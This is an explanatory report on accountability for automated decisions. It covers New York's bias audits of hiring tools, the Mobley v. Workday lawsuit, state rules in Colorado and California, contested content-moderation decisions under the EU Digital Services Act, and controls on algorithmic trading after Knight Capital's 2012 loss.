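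Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the cutoff. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The two shares are equal, so the auditor reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, the audit would not show that a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's.

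Auditors often don't know applicants' sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find by early November 2024, and 83% lacked this information for some applicants. In the first example above, suppose another 100 applicants had not stated their sex. If all of them were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 300, and the ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. If they were all women the tool selected, the ratio would rise to 1.56. The researchers made the same kind of calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Assuming instead that the missing applicants belonged to each group in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure was 28%.

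### What 155 students found on 391 websites

Few employers published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to look for both as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched for information on 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. The sample was also largely made up of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and other parts of the job market may differ.

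The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used screening software, and others may have used it in a way that the law doesn't cover. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have published one. The researchers had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

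Two employers can use the same software and have different duties. Suppose both buy a program that scores CVs. The first employer gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and gives experience and a written test 30% each. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives the score 30% and the other two factors 35% each, so it doesn't need one. A candidate can't see these weights, so if she finds no audit on the second employer's website, she can't tell whether the law required one.

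Better enforcement would catch an employer that skipped a required audit, but it would not affect the second employer in this example, which has obeyed the law. To cover that employer, the city would have to change the law's definition of a covered tool. Wright and colleagues suggest including any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give the result.

Some employers probably did break the law. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. They also said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market had ratios below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. The auditors' recollections are weaker evidence than the unpublished audits would be, but they suggest that employers mostly published good results.

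Employers have a clear reason not to publish their audit results. Anyone suing a company for discrimination could use a low impact ratio on its website as evidence. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A lawsuit could cost far more, so a company lawyer could reasonably advise risking the fine. The law does not specify whether the city should count violations by tool, by job or by applicant, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) assumes it is by tool.

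In the larger collection of audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is closer to that of Wright and colleagues than it looks, although it seems less favourable to the tools. If every audit had 23 ratios, as the city's sample audit does, and low ratios were scattered among them at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

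Gerchick and colleagues also found audits that could not have measured a tool's real effects. In one, the auditor invented applicants' scores with a random number generator. Other audits pooled data from several employers that used the same software, which the law allows, but readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The law requires a new audit every year for as long as an employer uses the tool, but the researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023.

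### How the city enforced the law

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for complaints. In testimony on another bill, it reported that it had not received a significant number and described its approach as "education-first". But to complain, a candidate has to know that an employer used an automated tool, that the law covered it and that the employer had failed in its duties. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers complied, just as it was poor evidence of correct decisions in the British Child Benefit case.

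Complaints did not always reach DCWP either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and operators misdirected 75% of them. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

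DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including some involving the auditors' independence and the data they used. The Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective". But all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so neither figure indicates how many others should have published one and did not.

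Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that it could and rarely did. The Comptroller seems more likely to be right, because DCWP defended its approach by citing a lack of resources, not a lack of legal powers. DCWP accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, use technical experts and monitor whether audits are up to date. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, so employers that publish nothing still face little risk of enforcement.

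### The employers' and vendors' case

Employers that publish no audit often have a legitimate reason. After two rounds of public comment, the city chose a narrow definition of the tools that need an audit, which exempts employers that treat a score as one minor factor among several. Employers usually rent their software and can't examine the vendor's data, yet the law puts the whole duty on them. They also have reason to worry that lawyers or journalists will treat a low impact ratio based on a handful of applicants as proof of bias.

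Some employers hoped the tools would find candidates they would otherwise have overlooked, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), but the same article describes a tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Human recruiters discriminate too, and Local Law 144 requires no audit of them. If an employer responds to the law by going back to reading CVs by hand, nobody will know whether women or minority candidates are better off.

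Most of these objections apply to publishing the ratios, not to calculating them. An employer could send its figures to a regulator confidentially, and the regulator could investigate persistent gaps. Candidates would then learn less, but few of them can find or understand the published audits anyway.

### Mobley v. Workday: suing the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which employers use to manage applications, and was rejected every time. In Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he recalled that one rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which convinced him that no person had read his application. The hour alone doesn't prove this, since employers can schedule emails. In February 2023 he sued Workday in a federal court in California.

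Mobley's lawyers argue that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which made it their agent. Federal discrimination law applies to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. The lawyers also rely on "disparate impact", the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the agent theory. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and held that Workday was not an employment agency, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

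If the agent theory succeeds at trial, a vendor could be liable for the effects of its software at every company that uses it. Local Law 144 puts no duty on vendors and only requires employers to report their ratios, while a court can award damages or order a company to change its practices.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts apply a lenient standard at this stage and look more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence. Workday told the court that its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights, and that it might have to notify hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", as quoted in Mealey's *Judge Certifies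 Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

Private lawsuits of this kind matter more now because federal agencies are withdrawing from such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop relying on disparate impact, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes.

Workday lost most of the important rulings in 2026. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reported. In June, she let claims under California law proceed even for people who had applied for jobs in other states. The applicants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In July, she refused to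 let Workday appeal the March ruling early.

On 1 June a judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The applicants therefore can't see the results and will have to measure the effects themselves. A lawsuit can thus fail to uncover the kind of figure that New York requires employers to publish. The ruling is not evidence that the results were bad, and Workday told ITPro that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

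On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by then, and that the applicants also want to bring race, sex and disability claims for potentially millions of others. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three features in dispute, trained them on different data, and left each customer to decide whether and how to use them. After nearly four years of litigation, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

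Workday's argument also raises a doubt about New York's pooled audits. If employers set up the software so differently that a court can't judge their results together, an audit that combines their data is a poor guide to any one employer's results. If the combined figures are informative, they support the applicants' view that their claims can be judged together.

### What Colorado and California chose instead

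Neither Colorado nor California copied New York's yearly published audit. The table summarises their main rules for employers, as described by the National Law Review and a November 2026 Legal 500 article.

| Rules | Tools they cover | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | Any tool that helps an employer decide | The employer must not discriminate unlawfully. Its testing for bias, or lack of testing, counts as evidence. | October 2025 |
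| California privacy regulations | Tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions | The employer must give notice and access, assess risks and, with exceptions, let people opt out. | January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence a decision | The employer must give notice, correct wrong data and offer human review. | January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Tools that employers use for discipline or dismissal | A person must corroborate the result. | July 2027 |

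Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024. It would have required employers that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, starting at the end of June 2026. In May 2026, the state replaced it with SB 26-189. According to Legal 500, the new law has no such general duty but keeps the earlier law's approach of informing people and letting them challenge the result. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell employers about a tool's intended uses and known limitations, and both must keep records for at least three years.

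The original law would have made employers responsible for preventing discrimination. Under the new one, much depends on whether rejected applicants object, and an applicant who sees only her own result can't know that a tool rejects older people twice as often as younger ones. But the new law covers more tools than New York's. According to Mondaq's guide to the state laws, it can apply even if a person independently reviews the tool's output, so an employer can't avoid it just by giving the score slightly less weight than the interview.

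Colorado can't enforce its law for now. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the 2024 act, and on 27 April the court approved an agreed order that also covers the act's replacement. The order bars the state's attorney general from opening investigations or cases over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a planned request to suspend the law. The plaintiff must file that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final regulations. If the court rules on 1 March, for example, the attorney general can't act on violations that occur before 16 March. Employers still have to comply from January because the order doesn't strike down the law.

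California's privacy regulations don't apply if the person making the decision understands the tool's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. These conditions resemble the European test for meaningful human involvement. When the regulations do apply, people can generally opt out of the automated decision. An employer can deny job applicants this opt-out if its tool works for the intended purpose, assesses their ability to do the job and does not discriminate. The employer must still give notice before using the tool, answer requests for access and assess the risks.

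California's civil rights regulations give employers a better reason to test their tools than New York's law does. An employer accused of discrimination can cite recent, thorough testing and how it responded to the results, and an applicant can cite a lack of testing. In New York, an audit mainly creates a document that others can use against the employer. But a California employer that finds a problem and ignores it also creates evidence against itself, so some may still prefer not to test.

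SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss an employee on the basis of an automated system alone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer must give the employee a human contact and explain how to request the data. The reviewer can consult personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witnesses, but may instead use the same data the system used. If software flags a warehouse worker for scanning too few parcels, a manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same low number, even if the scanner is broken.

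## Content removal in Europe: contesting millions of automated decisions

Online platforms make far more automated decisions than employers or benefit agencies do, and European law gives people a right to challenge those decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers removed posts, suspended accounts and delisted products. It has applied to all but the smallest platforms since February 2024. People can also use it to challenge a platform's refusal to remove something they reported.

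Platforms must send the European Commission a record of each decision. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows 3.8 billion records for the 180 days to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. They came from 367 platforms, which marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Most of these decisions probably did not involve posts. Maynard's *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons* notes that a few marketplaces dominate the total, and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

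### Why platforms remove first and review later

Among social networks, TikTok relies most heavily on automated removal. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). It had 3,738 moderators for the region at the time, 41% fewer than in October 2024.

Removals are only part of how a platform enforces its rules. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the reports that eight large social networks published for the second half of 2025. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative under its terms and conditions. At five minutes each, reviewing these actions beforehand would have required about 14,600 people working eight hours a day, seven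 days a week. At thirty seconds each, about 1,500 people would have been enough, but they would have had little time to consider context or look up an unfamiliar slur. A video that incites violence would also stay online until someone reviewed it.

The DSA therefore relies on reviewing decisions when someone complains, which takes far fewer people. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints in the same six months. At five minutes each, about 870 people could have handled them.

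### One photograph, from removal to restoration

In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the case but does not state whether software removed the picture. The DSA entitles someone in the photographer's position to receive an explanation, complain to the platform, seek an independent opinion and go to court.

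Article 17 requires the platform to send a statement of reasons that sets out the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the content broke, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the result. The statement must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) criticises this standard because no benchmark or guidance defines it.

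Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not decide it by automated means alone. This leaves much the same loophole as the word "solely" in the GDPR.

A complaint is also of limited use if the user can't explain what the platform got wrong. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (EU Reporter, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the problem was that the platforms limited users' explanations and supporting evidence. Meta, which owns both networks, denies any breach and says it has changed its appeals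 process since the DSA came into force.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, asked for the photograph and compared it with Facebook's nudity policy. The photographer had blurred both nipples, as the policy required, so the centre recommended that Meta restore the picture and show it only to adults. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the photographer submitted the dispute.

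Meta could have refused, because these bodies' decisions do not bind platforms. A user who wants a binding order has to go to court, which the DSA allows at any stage, but few people would pay a lawyer to recover one photograph. The DSA also gives users a right to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act.

### Complaints made and decisions reversed

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) covers complaints to platforms over the longest period. It counts 165 million decisions that users had appealed to the platforms themselves since the Act began to apply. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives more recent figures, added up from the reports of very large platforms, which have at least 45 million users in the EU.

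| Stage | Period | Result | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to platforms | Start of the DSA to February 2026 | 165 million appealed decisions, 30% reversed | European Commission |
| Complaints to very large platforms | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million decided, 39.1% reversed at least in part | Platforms' reports, added up by Maynard |
| Disputes at outside bodies | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed, 52% of closed cases overturned | European Commission |
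| Disputes at outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 14,989 submitted, 7,770 decided, 85.5% against the platform | Platforms' reports, added up by Maynard |
| Disputes at Appeals Centre Europe | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 decided, 2,907 of them after seeing the content, of which 59% overturned | Appeals Centre Europe |

The 39.1% excludes Google Search, for which Google reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Outside bodies received about one dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Many users may not know that these bodies exist, and Appeals Centre Europe accuses platforms of doing too little to tell them.

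The 85.5% figure is probably high because platforms often fail to take part, rather than because they are nearly always wrong when an outsider checks. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can rule for the user by default, and 72% of its decisions were default decisions. Adding the cases where it saw the content and overturned the platform's decision brings the total to 88%. This is close to Maynard's figure, which does not separate defaults from other rulings.

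Even the centre's 59% overstates the chance of success for someone in the photographer's position, because most of the cases behind it concerned posts that a platform had left up. When a platform had removed a post and then gave it to the centre, the centre overturned 52% of nearly 600 decisions. For suspended accounts, it overturned 35% of decisions, but it had received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and those may not be typical.

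RTÉ (2025) reported that the centre would be funded by fees that platforms pay for each case, which gives it a reason to attract more cases. It started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, a review body that Meta created and funded, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The DSA requires certified bodies to be financially independent of platforms and forbids them to link their members' pay to the outcome of a case.

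### Two readings of a high reversal rate

In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed its original decision in 46.2% of the complaints it ruled on. This may be because its system often errs, or because users complain mainly when they have a strong case.

PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reported that TikTok and Meta had reversed 35% of 16 million challenged decisions in late 2024, and concluded that more than a third of all their moderation decisions were unjustified. But nobody had challenged most of their decisions, so the 35% figure can't be applied to all of them.

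TikTok received complaints equal to about 6% of the actions it took on its own initiative, and it reversed 7.1 million decisions, equal to about 2.8% of those actions. The error rate would be 2.8% if every reversal corrected a mistake and all the unchallenged actions were right, but 46% if the unchallenged actions were wrong as often as the challenged ones. As with UnitedHealth's denials, the figures on challenged decisions are consistent with either rate.

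TikTok has also published a figure that supports the second reading. Later checks confirmed 97.6% of the decisions it made without human review in that half-year, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. Even if only the other 2.4% were wrong, that is 6.2 million errors in 258.7 million decisions. But TikTok reversed 7.1 million decisions, so the checks and the complaints can't both measure the same errors in the same decisions. Some complaints may have concerned posts that TikTok had left up, or decisions by moderators, who may err more often than the software. The staff who handle complaints may also be more lenient than those who do the checks. TikTok could settle the matter by publishing its method.

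YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints. It also imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which the DSA allows when people repeatedly abuse the complaint system. If those suspensions were justified, many YouTube users complain without a strong case, and the low reversal rate doesn't prove that YouTube moderates more accurately than TikTok.

At the other extreme, the fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% and Google Shopping 90.3%. Some of these reversals may not have corrected mistakes. A seller who adds a missing safety label after a removal can get the product listed again, even though the platform was right to remove it.

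A random sample of decisions that nobody appealed would show which of the two readings is right. Suppose an auditor drew 1,000 such removals from TikTok, mixed them with posts TikTok had left up, and had trained reviewers judge them all without knowing what TikTok had decided. If the reviewers found 24 wrong removals, the true error rate for these removals would probably be between 1.6% and 3.5%, and the high reversal rate would mostly be due to which cases users chose to appeal. If they found 400, the system would be wrongly removing posts on a vast scale. Checking the removals at five minutes each would take 83 hours. Checking a separate sample of 1,000 removals for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one person's working year.

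The platforms and their auditors can draw this sample, but outside researchers can't draw it from the public database, which excludes the removed content to protect privacy.

### What the statements of reasons contain

A user who wants to complain has to know which rule the platform applied. Ranucci and her co-authors cite a 2024 estimate that over 99.8% of statements in the database rely on the platform's own terms rather than a law. The earlier research they summarise found that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields and often give formulaic explanations. In one of those studies, nearly half of the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the mandatory category.

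The database's design may be partly to blame. Platforms must choose one of 17 categories, including a catch-all for other violations of their terms. Nudity is an optional subcategory of this catch-all, so Facebook could have correctly filed the Czech photograph under "other violation". If it left the subcategory blank, nobody reading the record would know that the dispute was about nudity.

Ranucci and colleagues also had a language model sort the written policies of 31 services into the 17 categories. It chose the catch-all category more often than any other, although it had no legal risk to avoid. This is weak evidence, because the model's choices agreed poorly with those of the one person who checked a sample. Regardless of the model's results, the categories in the published form overlap. Ranucci and colleagues propose adding a compulsory field for the kind of rule that the platform enforced.

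Users may receive better explanations than the database contains, because a platform can quote a user's post in a private notice to her but can't publish it in the database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) assessed 25 database entries from 25 platforms but did not examine the notices the platforms sent to users.

The database is also incomplete. YouTube reported 30 million actions on users' content under its terms in the second half of 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 matching records. X reported 20.9 million actions but submitted no records of them. TikTok took a median of 17.6 days to submit a record and X took 30.9, although the law requires platforms to submit records "without undue delay".

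The records of automation are no more reliable. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own reports describe extensive automation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already pointed out this mismatch. The overall figure of 43% therefore depends heavily on how each company fills in one field. Since July 2025 the reports and the database have used the same categories, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* presents this as a way to expose such mismatches. The change has made them easier to find, but platforms have yet to correct them.

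### What the yearly audits examine

Article 37 requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor may not have sold the platform other related services in the previous twelve months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers the platform's legal duties, whereas New York's hiring audits cover a single ratio. The auditor gives a positive or negative opinion on each duty, and a platform that receives a negative opinion has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't.

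In the 2024/2025 audits, auditors gave more negative opinions on content moderation duties than on any others, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*. The duty to run an internal complaint system was among those with the most negative opinions. KPMG sells audits itself, but its finding agrees with the Commission's preliminary view of Meta. The count doesn't show how serious the failings were, since a platform could receive a negative opinion either for answering complaints late or for having no qualified staff.

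A platform can have a positive audit opinion, a complaint form, trained staff and prompt replies and still remove the wrong posts. The DSA gives auditors access to all the data they need, so they could draw the random sample described above and publish the error rate. But the platform chooses and pays its auditor, who may be reluctant to do this unless the Commission requires it.

### How platforms treat decisions that don't bind them

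The DSA obliges platforms to engage with dispute bodies in good faith. Appeals Centre Europe's experience suggests that many platforms do this only partly. By March 2026 it had received over 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta had supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Some platforms told the centre that they could not find the content. Others argued that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21 of the DSA, but the centre disagrees.

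A user who wins by default may get nothing. The centre hasn't seen the post that led to the suspension, so it can't tell the platform that the suspension was wrong. The centre says frustrated users write to it every week.

The centre's decisions on the merits often have little effect either. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on hate speech disputes submitted by three civil society groups. It knows of only a handful that were carried out, and the platforms rejected the rest or did not reply. After a football match in March 2026, another group reported racist comments on Instagram. The centre found against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed, but several of the comments stayed online.

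There are reasons not to make these decisions binding. Users can choose among several certified bodies, which may interpret the same rule differently, and a body that earns a fee for each case could attract users by ruling in their favour. But these concerns do not justify ignoring a decision. If platforms had to respond to each decision within a fixed time and give reasons, they could still refuse to follow it, and a regulator could see how often they did. The centre does not receive consistent data on what platforms do with its decisions. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission are discussing common standards in 2026.

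### Faulty rules and pooled complaints

A user who wins an appeal gets her post back, but the badly written rule it broke still applies to everyone else. Robodebt survived years of successful appeals for this reason. The DSA has a similar weakness because Appeals Centre Europe rules only on individual disputes and makes no general observations about a policy. It mainly checks whether a platform followed its own policies, so a decision that correctly applies an overly broad policy will usually stand.

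Complaints can still expose a faulty rule, or software that misapplies a good one, if someone examines them together. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 65% of 100 removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, and 48% of 229 removals under their rules on nudity. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. It is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault, because people with weak cases may be more likely to complain about nudity removals than about the others.

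The Slovak group digiQ disputed platforms' decisions to leave up posts attacking Roma people, migrants and other groups, most of them in Slovak. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the cases where it saw the content. One successful dispute would have removed at most one post, but the disputes together suggest that the platforms' filters work badly in Slovak. DigiQ chose posts that it thought broke the rules, so the 84% is not an error rate for Slovak posts in general.

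In March 2026 the centre gave cases from digiQ and two other groups to the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The board published its second report on systemic risks that July (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce these risks, and it lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way to reduce them. A regulator can therefore use a pattern of ignored decisions as evidence, even though the decisions are not binding.

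Platforms can find these patterns most easily, because they hold every complaint and know which rule and software version produced each decision. They can also correct a rule for everyone at once. Meta's risk report describes how the company recognised and reversed excessive enforcement in late 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms report to EU regulators under DSA*, although it is unclear whether complaints prompted the change. Outsiders have much less information, because the catch-all categories hide which rule a platform applied and some platforms redact key moderation figures from their risk reports, PYMNTS reports. If each platform had to publish its reversal rate for every rule and language, a regulator could use those rates to decide where to draw the first random samples.

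## Automated trading: limits and stops set before the system acts

A social network can restore a wrongly removed post months later, after someone complains, but trading software that buys the wrong shares can lose hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour. Financial regulators therefore require securities firms to set limits that no order may exceed, to check that those limits work, and to be able to stop the software at once. They don't require anyone to review each order. About a year after American brokers came under such a rule, one of the largest suffered a loss of this kind without working limits to prevent it.

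### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed Knight's failure in the settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's router took customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders, which it sent to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

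On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight's new code for the programme was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

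From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders carrying the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. Power Peg processed 212 customer orders, and as a result Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

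Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too. After about 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million.

Senior staff had seen the problem when the market opened. Unwanted shares were piling up in an account. Knight had set a $2 million limit for that account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed $2 million within the first second. Software could have blocked the next order before anyone watching a screen could react.

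Knight's error also distorted the prices at which some other investors bought or sold. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The penalty was about 2.6% of what Knight had already lost. In trading, the risk of such a loss is a far stronger deterrent than a fine, yet it had not led Knight to connect its own limit.

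### The market access rule and the chief executive's signature

The SEC adopted the rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. It covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through them. Such a broker must have controls designed to refuse:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that are outside set limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

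The broker must manage these controls itself, with a narrow exception for some checks on regulatory compliance. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff allow a broker to hand control of these checks to a client only if the client is also a broker, is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that the controls comply with the rule.

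Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the SEC found that the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. The review did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

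Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. In it, he certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC found the certificate defective, but accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that he had believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him to rely on. Correct wording would probably have changed nothing, because everyone who signed believed the controls complied.

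A signature can still be useful because it gives one senior person a reason to ask for evidence. That reason was missing in Australia, where DEWR's lawyers and policy staff each assumed that the other group understood the payment software. But Knight's chief executive received assurances and no test results. A better certificate would report a test. For example, it could state that the firm sent $3 million of dummy orders through an account with a $2 million limit and the system refused the excess. A department head could similarly certify that staff had run invented cases through the benefits software and compared each result with the current law.

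### Two caps applied to eight orders

Limits can bound a loss even if no one predicted its cause. Suppose a firm lets a program buy shares but not sell shares it doesn't own, and caps each order at $1 million and total purchases at $5 million. Every order states the most the firm will pay, and the total includes accepted orders that have not yet gone through. Selling shares does not free up room under the total cap, which only a person can reset.

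| Order | Value | Total if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.8m | $0.8m | Accepted |
| 2 | $1.5m | $2.3m | Refused, over the order cap |
| 3 | $0.9m | $1.7m | Accepted |
| 4 | $1.0m | $2.7m | Accepted |
| 5 | $1.0m | $3.7m | Accepted |
| 6 | $0.9m | $4.6m | Accepted |
| 7 | $0.7m | $5.3m | Refused, over the total cap |
| 8 | $0.3m | $4.9m | Accepted |

The firm has committed $4.9 million. It loses $490,000 if the shares fall by 10% and the full $4.9 million if they become worthless. Fees aside, no sequence of orders can cost the firm more than $5 million, however fast the program sends them and whatever has gone wrong with the program.

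The firm needs both a cap on each order and a total cap. A cap on each order would have done little to protect Knight, whose 4 million trades averaged about 99 shares each. A total cap alone would let through a single mistaken order for $5 million.

Real firms can't guarantee a maximum loss this easily. Many sell shares they don't own and lose money if the price rises, which it can do without limit. A firm may also cap how much it holds at any moment but not how much it buys in total. A faulty program could then repeatedly buy $5 million of shares and sell them at a 0.5% loss. Each round would cost $25,000, so a thousand rounds would cost $25 million without the firm ever exceeding its cap. EU rules therefore also limit how many times a trading strategy can repeat without a person's approval.

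### What the EU requires before, during and after trading

The main EU rules on automated trading are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU. Before using a trading algorithm, a firm must test it on systems separate from those that trade, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also set limits on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds and the number of markets it uses.

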